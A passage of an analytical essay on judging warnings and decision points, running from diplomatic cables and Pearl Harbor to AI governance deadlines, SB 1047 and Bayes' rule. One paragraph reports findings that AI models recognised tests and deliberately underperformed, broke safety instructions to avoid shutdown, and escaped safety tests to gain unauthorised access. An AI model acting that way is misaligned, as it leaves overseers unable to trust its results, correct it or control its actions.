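|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' labels | 17 | 753 | 151 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Trained model | 27 | 173 | 141 | 13.5% | 16% |

Both precision figures are low, but picking cables at random would have given about 0.05%. The labels were roughly forty times as precise as that, and the model about 260 times. The labels wrongly marked only 0.2% of the cables that historians passed over, but historians chose so few cables that 98% of the marked ones were false alarms.

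The model was trained on choices that historians made decades later, which nobody could have used in 1979. The researchers also set the cut-off for "important" at whatever level gave the best F1 score, for both the model and the labels. In these respects, the figures overstate how well either could identify important events at the time.

In another respect, these scores understate performance. The researchers read all 173 of the model's mistakes and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. Historians had no reason to print every cable about a long negotiation. If those 83 count as correct, the model's precision rises to 55%, although it still missed most of the cables the historians chose. Nobody checked all 753 of the labels' mistakes in the same way, so the gap between the model and the diplomats may be smaller or larger than it appears.

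One of the cables the model rated least likely to be chosen was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. Its sender had classed it as an administrative matter. Historians could later see it as part of the history of gay rights, but, as in the cases Danto had in mind, that judgment depended on a change in society that had barely begun.

The highest-scoring cables give more support to people's judgment at the time. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, based on their senders' labels, eight concerned events that the researchers count among the most important of the period, including the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador. Ten cables are a small sample, and the researchers judged the events' importance knowing how they had turned out. Diplomats can plausibly recognise a revolution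 while it is going on, but the first sale of a new refrigerant looks much more like routine business.

The model may be more useful for narrowing a search than for identifying individual events. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) reports that a version tuned for this purpose discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those the historians chose. At that rate, about 12,900 of the 1979 cables would have been left to read, including about 134 that the historians chose. This might help an archivist, but a minister would still have to read about 95 unimportant cables for every important one.

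### How far cables resemble warnings

The historians chose cables to make the official record thorough and accurate, not to identify the causes of later events. The record may therefore include a well-written summary of a negotiation even if the summary changed nothing, and omit a minor decision that set a technology on its course because it left no document worth printing. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the selection also depended on the subjective judgment of a few historians.

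The labels are an imperfect guide to what diplomats thought. Almost all of the 25 highest-scoring cables that historians left out were secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A diplomat may need to keep such a contact secret without expecting anyone to remember it forty years later.

Another difference is that many cables only report what has happened and offer the reader no choice, whereas a warning that passes the four-part test must state an option as well as a danger. The 2.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many warnings about technology prove right. The same arithmetic applies to warnings, though, because when important ones are rare enough, even people with fairly good judgment will flag mostly unimportant ones.

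### Pearl Harbor and the irrelevant signals

The best-known study of a missed warning, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), also discusses diplomatic cables. Before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In passages quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter writes that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. She concludes that the country had the relevant material but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material.

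She gives several reasons why nobody picked out the right signals. No person or agency ever had all of them at once. The few officials who could see the decoded messages saw them only briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. Washington was also receiving a vast number of signals about the war in Europe. Alerts in June, July and October of 1941 had already proved false, which affected how people reacted in December. Japan did not settle on the attack until the last minute, so for much of that year even a perfect spy could have reported only a plan that might change.

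The historian David Kahn rejected Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation of the Pearl Harbor surprise in The New York Review of Books in 1982, calling it a failure of collection rather than analysis. He accepted that irrelevant messages had obscured the picture. Between 1 August and 6 December 1941, the Americans deciphered 20 Japanese messages about ship movements at Pearl Harbor, but also 23 about the Panama Canal and 59 about the Philippines. But Kahn argued that even perfect sorting would not have revealed the attack, because none of the intercepted messages mentioned it. To learn of it, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese government offices, regular flights over the Japanese fleet or listening posts on ships near Japan.

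Kahn seems right that nobody could have worked out the time and place of the Pearl Harbor attack from the intelligence the Americans had. But his statement that "not one shred of intelligence" ever mentioned an attack there goes too far if readers take it to mean that nothing drew attention to the base. In the same article, he says that the Japanese had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas to report more precisely on the warships there, and he thinks somebody should have told the naval commander in Hawaii. This information was a reason to watch Pearl Harbor more closely than the message counts suggested, though it did not reveal an attack.

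Whether Wohlstetter or Kahn is right, the evidence that singled out Pearl Harbor was weak, so it is hard to argue that officials could have recognised the coming attack in any detail. Wohlstetter's account implies that they needed a better way to sort the information they had, while Kahn's implies that they needed to gather more. Asbestos in 1906 looks more like Kahn's version, because confirming the nine deaths that Montague Murray reported would have required evidence beyond his testimony.

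Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, also disputes that warnings fail mainly because they get lost among irrelevant signals. He compares surprise attacks that succeeded with cases in which intelligence worked, and concludes that precise information about a particular attack, and leaders willing to listen to it, matter more than imagination or better analysis. His comparison is better evidence than a single disaster because it shows what was different when intelligence worked. His conclusion applies less directly to hazardous substances, since nobody plans the harm or sets a date for it.

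Wohlstetter advised accepting uncertainty and making plans that work without a clear warning. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought this was unnecessarily gloomy because the government had since removed many of the weaknesses she described. Better organisation can bring scattered reports together, but it doesn't help if nobody has made the relevant report. Her advice resembles Collingridge's, because people have less need to see a danger in advance when they can easily correct their decision.

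### Language models trained only on old text

Historians can't view the events of 1941 without knowing what happened next, so some researchers are now trying to build a substitute observer from language models. These are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict the next word. Ordinary models are unsuitable because their training text describes the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that apparent foresight in such a model could simply be memorised hindsight.

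Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had seen the answers to some of the questions in training. If the instruction had worked, they would have done about equally well on the questions whose answers they had seen and those they had not. Measured by Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, the instruction removed only 48% of the advantage on questions with answers the models had seen.

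Some questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. A model trained on text from that period scored 0.136, and one trained on text that stopped earlier scored 0.204. Their scores were similar on questions that were new to both.

The result resembles that of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students could not set aside an ending they had read, although the causes may be quite different. When Li and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning under the instruction, more than 98% of the explanations made no reference to later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Historians can likewise cite only documents from the period and still rely on hindsight when choosing them.

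Another approach is to train a model only on text from the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes this as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, after modern models failed to imitate historical writers convincingly. Its example was a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Researchers have since built much larger ones. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931.

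Both teams scored later events by "surprise", which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the words of a short description of the event. Levine and colleagues tested nearly 5,000 events and found that surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cut-off dates, while for a modern model it stayed fairly flat.

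These results don't show that the later events were unforeseeable. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports similar tests with a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840. Surprise at events after 1840 also rose in other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained the work used in the test. The measure seems to depend largely on how much text about a given year a model was trained on. It also depends on wording, because a description full of new names will score as surprising even if people had long expected such an event. A journalist in 1913 might have foreseen a European war without being able to guess the names of its battles.

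Later knowledge also leaks into the training text. Old books carry modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' introductions, and some are misdated. An early version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after its cut-off, and the larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the same model's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe a 2026 of steamships and railways. Such a model can therefore make wrong forecasts even when its training text contains later information, and a correct forecast may come from that information, even if it is only a footnote.

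Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that even a model with no leaks of later information would not show what people of the time believed. Such a model reflects the text that people published and preserved. Books make up about 99% of TypewriterLM's training text, so it contains few of the private letters and memos in which people often gave early warnings.

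More information doesn't necessarily produce good forecasts either. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that giving modern models the relevant earlier knowledge improved their forecasts of new scientific events, but large errors remained, particularly about timing. This fits Danto's argument, although a model's failure doesn't prove that an expert with the same information would have failed too.

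A more useful test for missed decision points would be to have a model trained on text up to 1910 rank the previous decade's industrial health warnings by how serious they looked. If it ranked asbestos near the top, that would be some evidence that asbestos already stood out in the published record. Researchers would first have to collect the warnings that proved false, which historians have seldom tracked.

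## Claims that the time to intervene in AI is running out

Researchers can collect warnings about artificial intelligence now, including those that will prove false. People are making them in public before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight cannot yet have changed their wording. A common warning is that governments still have time to act but that it is running out. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what would make it too late to act and what people would see as that was happening.

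### How an AI window could close

The clearest case is the release of a model's weights, the numbers computed in training that make up the finished model. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025, points out that nobody can withdraw access after the release and that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

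The window for restricting access to AI closes one level of ability at a time. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software vulnerability. According to the panel, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, and developers have kept specialised models with these abilities from general release. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that scores as well, restricting access to that level of skill will no longer work, and an observer could date the change to the day. How much harm would follow depends partly on which vulnerabilities defenders have already fixed. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

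Growing investment and dependence would close a window for intervention more slowly, by entrenching AI. The panel puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026. The signs of entrenchment would be legislators dropping rules because of their cost, ministries being unable to change supplier, and companies threatening to leave. *The closing window for AI governance*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions. But heavy spending alone does not show that a window has closed. Governments got rid of asbestos and leaded petrol, though decades late, even after both were deeply entrenched.

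AI could also speed up AI research until institutions cannot keep pace. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. In three years, task length would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and 512-fold if it doubled every four. If AI were driving its own progress, the doubling time should keep shrinking, and the panel shows it falling from 6.6 to 4.6 months after October 2024. But companies were also buying far more computing power in that period, so it is unclear from the trend how much of the acceleration came from AI.

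If rivalry between states hardened, the signs would be missing signatures on agreements and lost means of checking compliance. CFG observes that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its owners are training inside. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brookings, an American research institute, titled a briefing for a July dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yet in September the two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Rivalry can ease, so a chance to intervene that is lost because of it can return.

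Public attention was growing in the autumn of 2026, whereas fading attention would have meant fewer bills, fewer summits and less news coverage. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reported more demands for regulation, though little interest from the White House. Some analysts expect the best chance to come later. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. CFG thinks the same may be true of cooperation between rival powers, yet concludes that the window is "rapidly narrowing". Both statements could be right if domestic rules are getting harder to pass while a treaty depends on a crisis, but CFG's essay does not distinguish between domestic rules and treaties.

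### Deadlines since 2015

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the letter. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and hoped to prevent an arms race. They gave no date after which a ban would be useless.

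Governments did not agree on a ban. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. It is largely too late to act before armies adopt the technology, but a treaty could still limit its use. Governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, nearly eighty years after armies first used poison gas on a large scale.

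In March 2023, the same institute organised a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. The signatories had not predicted that it would be too late to act by September 2023, so the passing of six months did not prove them wrong about the danger.

Guterres set a firmer date in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023. He recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva for years under a convention on conventional arms, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Their expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Xinhua reported that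 Guterres repeated his call to "urgently launch negotiations" on 24 November, so that autumn's talks had very probably not started them. A treaty by the end of the year is now almost impossible.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for an international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of red lines to later talks but gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons.

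By early December governments had not reached an agreement of this kind. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for common limits in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations compete* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the closest step to an agreement, a statement later that month by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before a model's release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Those thresholds would resemble red lines, but nobody has agreed on them yet, and neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

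On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres set another deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will be accountable for the result.

### How an open window became a closing one

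In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the UN panel described how AI rules differ between countries and then wrote that "the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight remains open". The sentence gives no date and does not describe the window as closing.

News coverage was more urgent. In *AI explained*, an article for the UN's own news service, Dickinson (2026) wrote that the window remained open "but may not stay that way for long". The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) said in its headline that the window for governing AI was closing, and attributed the warning to the panel. Euronews published *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026) the next day. A historian who relied on headlines could count two expert warnings that the window was closing, although the experts had written that it was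 open.

The journalists' worry has a basis in the panel's report. Elsewhere, the report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence, by which time it might be too late to intervene. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, went further in a separate message, writing that the race for advantage was creating risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". But the headlines presented the panel's conditional warning about waiting as a statement that time to intervene was already running out.

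Two urgent appeals that autumn set no deadline. In the Time article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, asked governments to ban AI far more capable than people. The only time limit in the title is "While We Still Can". In October, former US vice-president Kamala Harris spoke at a research institute in South Korea. The News International's *'Window is shutting'* (2026) reports that she named three dangers: cyberattacks, uncontrolled autonomous weapons and uncontrolled AI agents. The article mentions no deadline.

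| Claim | What people wanted done | By when | State in early December 2026 | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' letter, July 2015 | Ban autonomous weapons before an arms race starts | No date | No ban, and AI helps to select targets | Partly |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | At once | No pause | Yes, as a request |
| Guterres, July 2023 | Conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons | 2026 | Guterres still asking for negotiations | Yes |
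| CFG, 2025 | Set up rules and safety standards | No date | Some rules, no global standard | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Agree on red lines with enforcement | End of 2026 | No agreement | Yes |
| UN panel, July 2026 | Share evidence standards and coordinate oversight | No date | A call from 21 countries | No |
| Miotti, September 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence | "While we still can" | No international ban | Only whether a ban exists |
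| Harris, October 2026 | Adopt safeguards against three dangers | No date | No common safeguards | No |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Develop a framework for AI risks | November 2027 | Pending | Yes |

For each "yes" entry, a reader can check whether people met the deadline, but not whether the chance to act ended when it passed. Nobody in the table named a date after which the proposed action would stop working. Governments will be able to negotiate red lines on 1 January 2027 much as they could the day before, though each expired deadline may make the next one somewhat less credible.

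To make a testable claim that the time to intervene is running out, someone would have to specify what will change. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2027 a developer will publish the weights of a model that scores above 80% on CyberGym, and that limiting access to such skills will then be pointless. Anyone could check the date and the score, and experts could use evidence to argue about whether limiting access had become pointless. The claim that "the window is rapidly narrowing" can't be proved wrong in this way, because it is compatible with governments acting successfully ten years later.

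### California's veto and the laws that followed

Critics already call some AI decisions missed chances. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity".

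Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He feared that it would give the public a false sense of security. Before the veto, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had argued that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would discourage them from sharing models, which would harm universities and small companies.

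In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost far less to train than its American rivals. Supporters of the veto could reasonably see this as confirming their objection, which did not come from hindsight because Newsom had put it in writing four months earlier. But in July 2026 the panel still found that only a handful of companies had trained frontier models, and that doing so took enormous computing power, so a threshold based on computing power would probably have caught most of the models that Wiener was worried about.

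Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's legislators had first voted for fines of up to $10 million.

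Neither law includes the audits that SB 1047 would have required. Illinois requires audits under its own SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than California's would have.

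The veto therefore stopped one bill, but states could still pass AI laws. SB 53, which followed, is narrower. It relies on disclosure and does not forbid developers to release an unreasonably dangerous model. Wiener's supporters can fairly say that the missing ban was the most important part of the vetoed bill, and that developers will release several generations of models before the first audits in Illinois. Their opponents can reply that three states have now passed laws that companies can follow without giving up open models.

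Neither group can show what SB 1047 would have achieved. Several leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the bill might have changed their conduct only a little. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year halt to enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A stricter California law might have won that proposal more support, or given other states a stronger model to copy.

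The vote in Congress was arguably a more important decision point than the veto. If the halt had become law, it would have blocked California, New York and Illinois together. Writers list the vote as a turning point less often, perhaps because it left things as they were.

### The Paris summit

Governments had held two international summits on AI safety before the one in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. France, which hosted the Paris summit with India, renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, jobs and public benefits.

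About 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because governments had not treated the risks of fast-improving AI urgently enough.

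The organisers could certainly have spent more time on safety. An international group of scientists led by Bengio had published a long report on AI risks less than two weeks earlier. It is much less likely that the summit could have produced a binding agreement. Donald Trump had been president for three weeks, and his government would not sign even a mild, voluntary declaration. A bolder text would have had fewer signatures unless the hosts had persuaded the US government to accept something it had publicly rejected.

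There was also a case for the wider agenda. Many governments have little influence over frontier models but must decide how to use AI in hospitals and schools, so they had little reason to attend meetings about dangers in other countries' laboratories. More of them joined in after Paris. India hosted a summit in February 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, and safety returned to the title for the Barbados meeting. The panel nevertheless describes the existing forums as partial and ad hoc. Paris may have slowed progress, but governments could still negotiate afterwards. It is harder to get the United States and China to accept binding limits, and that was already true before the summit.

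### The case for haste and the case for more time

People who want governments to hurry have a better argument than simply saying that time is short. It starts from the panel's evidence dilemma, which resembles Collingridge's dilemma on a faster timetable. Regulators usually allow a technology, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. This works badly when a mistake can't be undone, such as the release of a model's weights.

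The evidence may also be misleading when it arrives. The panel reports that some models can recognise a test and could deliberately perform worse on it, and that in laboratory settings AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. According to Stanciuc, the statement by 21 countries added that capable systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. A government should be willing to act on weaker evidence than usual if waiting could lead to an irreversible disaster and an early rule could be repealed.

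The argument depends on early rules being easy to repeal, and they may not be. CFG itself warns that the European Union's AI Act could be premature, could commit institutions to an approach that does not suit the technology, and will be hard to amend. Rules that require testing and disclosure carry less of this risk than a fixed list of technical requirements, because officials can use what they learn to revise the rules.

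Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most developed reason to think that much of the opportunity to intervene will last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations have to change before AI has most of its effects, and that this change will determine how quickly those effects arrive. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo.

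The panel provides some evidence for their view. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Findings on AI and jobs also differ by country. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If institutions make this much difference, governments can still influence the effects of a powerful model after it exists.

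Kapoor and his colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Automation could dramatically shorten the time available to governments if researchers mainly need faster coding and more experiments, but will shorten it less if they mainly need judgment about which questions are worth asking. The panel reports that agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours in RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, but succeeded less often on tasks of eight hours. These results are already out of date, and the panel treats them as a minimum.

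The argument from slow organisations is strongest for employment, education and public services, and weaker for harms that a few people can cause. A criminal who downloads a model does not have to retrain a workforce or persuade a hospital board. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan partly answer this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urging governments to reform institutions. Repairing vulnerable software, for instance, remains useful after attackers obtain a powerful model, but it would do less against a danger that spread faster than defenders could respond.

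Their position therefore still implies that governments should hurry, but to prepare for certain systems rather than prevent them, and preparation has no single deadline.

### Applying the four-part test before the outcome

An analyst can already check whether anyone has the power to act and whether anyone has recorded a warning. The analyst still has to forecast the probable effect of acting and compare the moment with other years to find evidence that sets it apart.

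| Proposed action | Open option | Probable effect | Recorded warning | Evidence that sets the moment apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold weights of models that are very good at attacking software | Yes for each developer, doubtful for all of them | Delay, until others train an equal model | Yes, with the option stated | Fairly strong before each release |
| Agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Partly, without the United States and China | Uncertain, since the lines and the checks are undecided | Yes | Weak for 2026 in particular |
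| Conclude an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026 | Barely, because one state can block consensus | Uncertain | Yes, since at least 2015 | Weak for 2026, though use in war is growing |
| Require independent audits of large developers | Yes, as Illinois has shown | Modest but useful | Yes, in SB 1047 | Moderate, as new models appear before audits begin |

There are now so many recorded warnings that they no longer help distinguish one proposal from another. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records Guterres saying at the launch of the panel's report, "We can no longer say we did not know." If a disaster follows, historians will probably quote that sentence. It would be good evidence that governments had heard of the danger, but not that July 2026 was the moment to act, because well-informed people had been making similar appeals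 for years.

The case for withholding weights is stronger because it rests on a specific event, a developer who can choose, and a reason the choice is hard to reverse. It resembles the case for the ban on multiple-warhead missile tests that Gerard Smith proposed in 1969, when officials could see from a schedule what they would lose with each further test. But a developer who withholds weights gains only the time that competitors need to catch up. The panel lists open-weight developers in China, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and elsewhere, so one company or government could extend the time to intervene but could not determine by how much.

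## How far the record should change confidence in such claims

The histories of asbestos, leaded petrol and multiple-warhead missiles make a new warning about AI easier to believe, because in each case somebody described the danger early and the people in charge did too little. But historians found those warnings by starting from the harm, so their work shows how often disasters were preceded by warnings. Anyone judging a new warning needs to know how often warnings are followed by disasters, and that proportion may be much lower.

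### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule links the two numbers. It starts from the prior, which is the probability that something is true before a new piece of evidence arrives, and gives the probability afterwards. People often take the prior from the base rate, meaning how common the thing is in the relevant group of cases. Let C mean that an intervention window is really closing, and W that somebody has warned that it is. Then:

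P(C | W) = P(W | C) × P(C) / [P(W | C) × P(C) + P(W | not C) × P(not C)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(W | C) is the hit rate and P(W | not C) is the false-alarm rate. In words, the chance that the window is closing, given a warning, is the probability of a correct warning divided by the probability of any warning.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the window is really closing in 100, a prior of 10%. With a hit rate of 0.9, people warn about 90 of these. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5, they also warn about 450 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 540 warnings, about 17%, are right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1, there would be 90 false warnings, and half of all warnings would be right.

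| Prior | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% |

A perfect hit rate raises the probability that a warning is correct only from 17% to 18%. Historians could therefore find another fifty ignored warnings and barely change how much anyone should believe the next one. To learn how far to trust it, they would need to find the warnings that were wrong.

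Nobody knows the false-alarm rate for claims about AI. If any statement by a prominent person that time is running out counts as a warning, the rate must be close to 1, because people now make such statements every year. Hearing another one should then barely change a reader's confidence that time is running out.

Neither Hansen and Tickner nor Allan Mazur measured a false-alarm rate in their counts of past hazards. Mazur asked whether the danger was real, not whether the time to act was running out. The two can differ, as with leaded petrol, which was dangerous in 1925 but which governments could still remove fifty years later.

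People also seem to give false alarms too little weight when the danger is rare. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people a known chance of drawing a black ball and losing $20, and let them pay $5 for protection. Participants also said how much they would pay for a hint about the ball's colour, knowing how often the hint would be wrong for each colour. They tended to offer too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. When black balls were rare, they did not lower their offers enough as false alarms became more costly.

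Ugarov and colleagues give a formula for what a hint is worth to somebody who cares only about average winnings. With a 10% chance of a black ball and a hit rate of 0.9, the hint is worth 90 cents if the false-alarm rate is 0.1 and nothing if the rate is 0.5. At the higher rate, a hint that the ball is black raises the chance of a black ball to only 17%, and 17% of the $20 loss is less than the $5 that protection costs.

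### What might make a warning more reliable

Claims may be false alarms less often when they state a mechanism, give a date or harm the speaker's own interests, but the evidence for each of these features is limited.

A mechanism lets other people check parts of a claim before the outcome is known. The philosopher William MacAskill offered some informal evidence for the value of mechanisms in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. For several years he had compared people who forecast from how things work, such as the exponential spread of a virus, with people who expect broad trends to continue. He thought the first group had done better on the coronavirus, the arrival of a vaccine, solar power and AI progress. But he wished he had done the comparison more formally, and a person who recalls such cases afterwards will probably remember the successes. Mechanisms can also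 mislead, as the theories behind the 1976 American flu forecast did.

Dating a claim probably helps later readers more than it helps the person who first hears it. People who care about their reputation may think harder before naming a year, but anyone can name one carelessly. The firmer benefit is that dates make it possible to count a person's false alarms.

The argument for trusting claims that take money or effort to make is that people won't spend either on saying something they don't believe. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), people with private information could send free messages or give up money to make those messages more credible. They preferred to send free messages, and began paying only as their interests moved further from the listener's. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) found that recipients trusted promises more often when these took more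 effort to send, but that the senders were not significantly more trustworthy.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory game that tested what happens when reporting misbehaviour becomes less risky for employees. An employer could misbehave, an employee could report it and a prosecutor could investigate. Under one set of rules, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report, which gave unproductive employees a reason to file false ones. This protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, but prosecutors responded to them less, and the expected gains in detection and deterrence did not appear.

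An earlier version of the study, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), attributed more of the problem to fraudulent reports and found that requiring facts, not just a belief, reduced it. The 2020 version concludes that false claims cannot fully explain why prosecutors responded less. Perhaps the prosecutors discounted reports simply because they knew reporting had become easy.

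Making warnings harder or riskier to give also silences people who are right. If it halved both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the first example, to 0.45 and 0.25, a warning would still have a 17% chance of being correct, and people would hear only half as many correct warnings. It makes warnings more reliable only if it deters mistaken speakers more than correct ones. Requiring evidence seems more likely to do that than the threat of losing one's job.

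### Whether this is the most influential time

The prior probability of such a claim matters as much as the quality of the warning, and philosophers have argued about how low it should be for the most sweeping version. Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, took this to mean that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

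He used "influence" to mean how much good a person can expect to do by spending resources directly instead of investing them for later, which depends partly on what the person knows. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential. This distinction is close to the one between a moment that offered an effective option and a moment that people could recognise.

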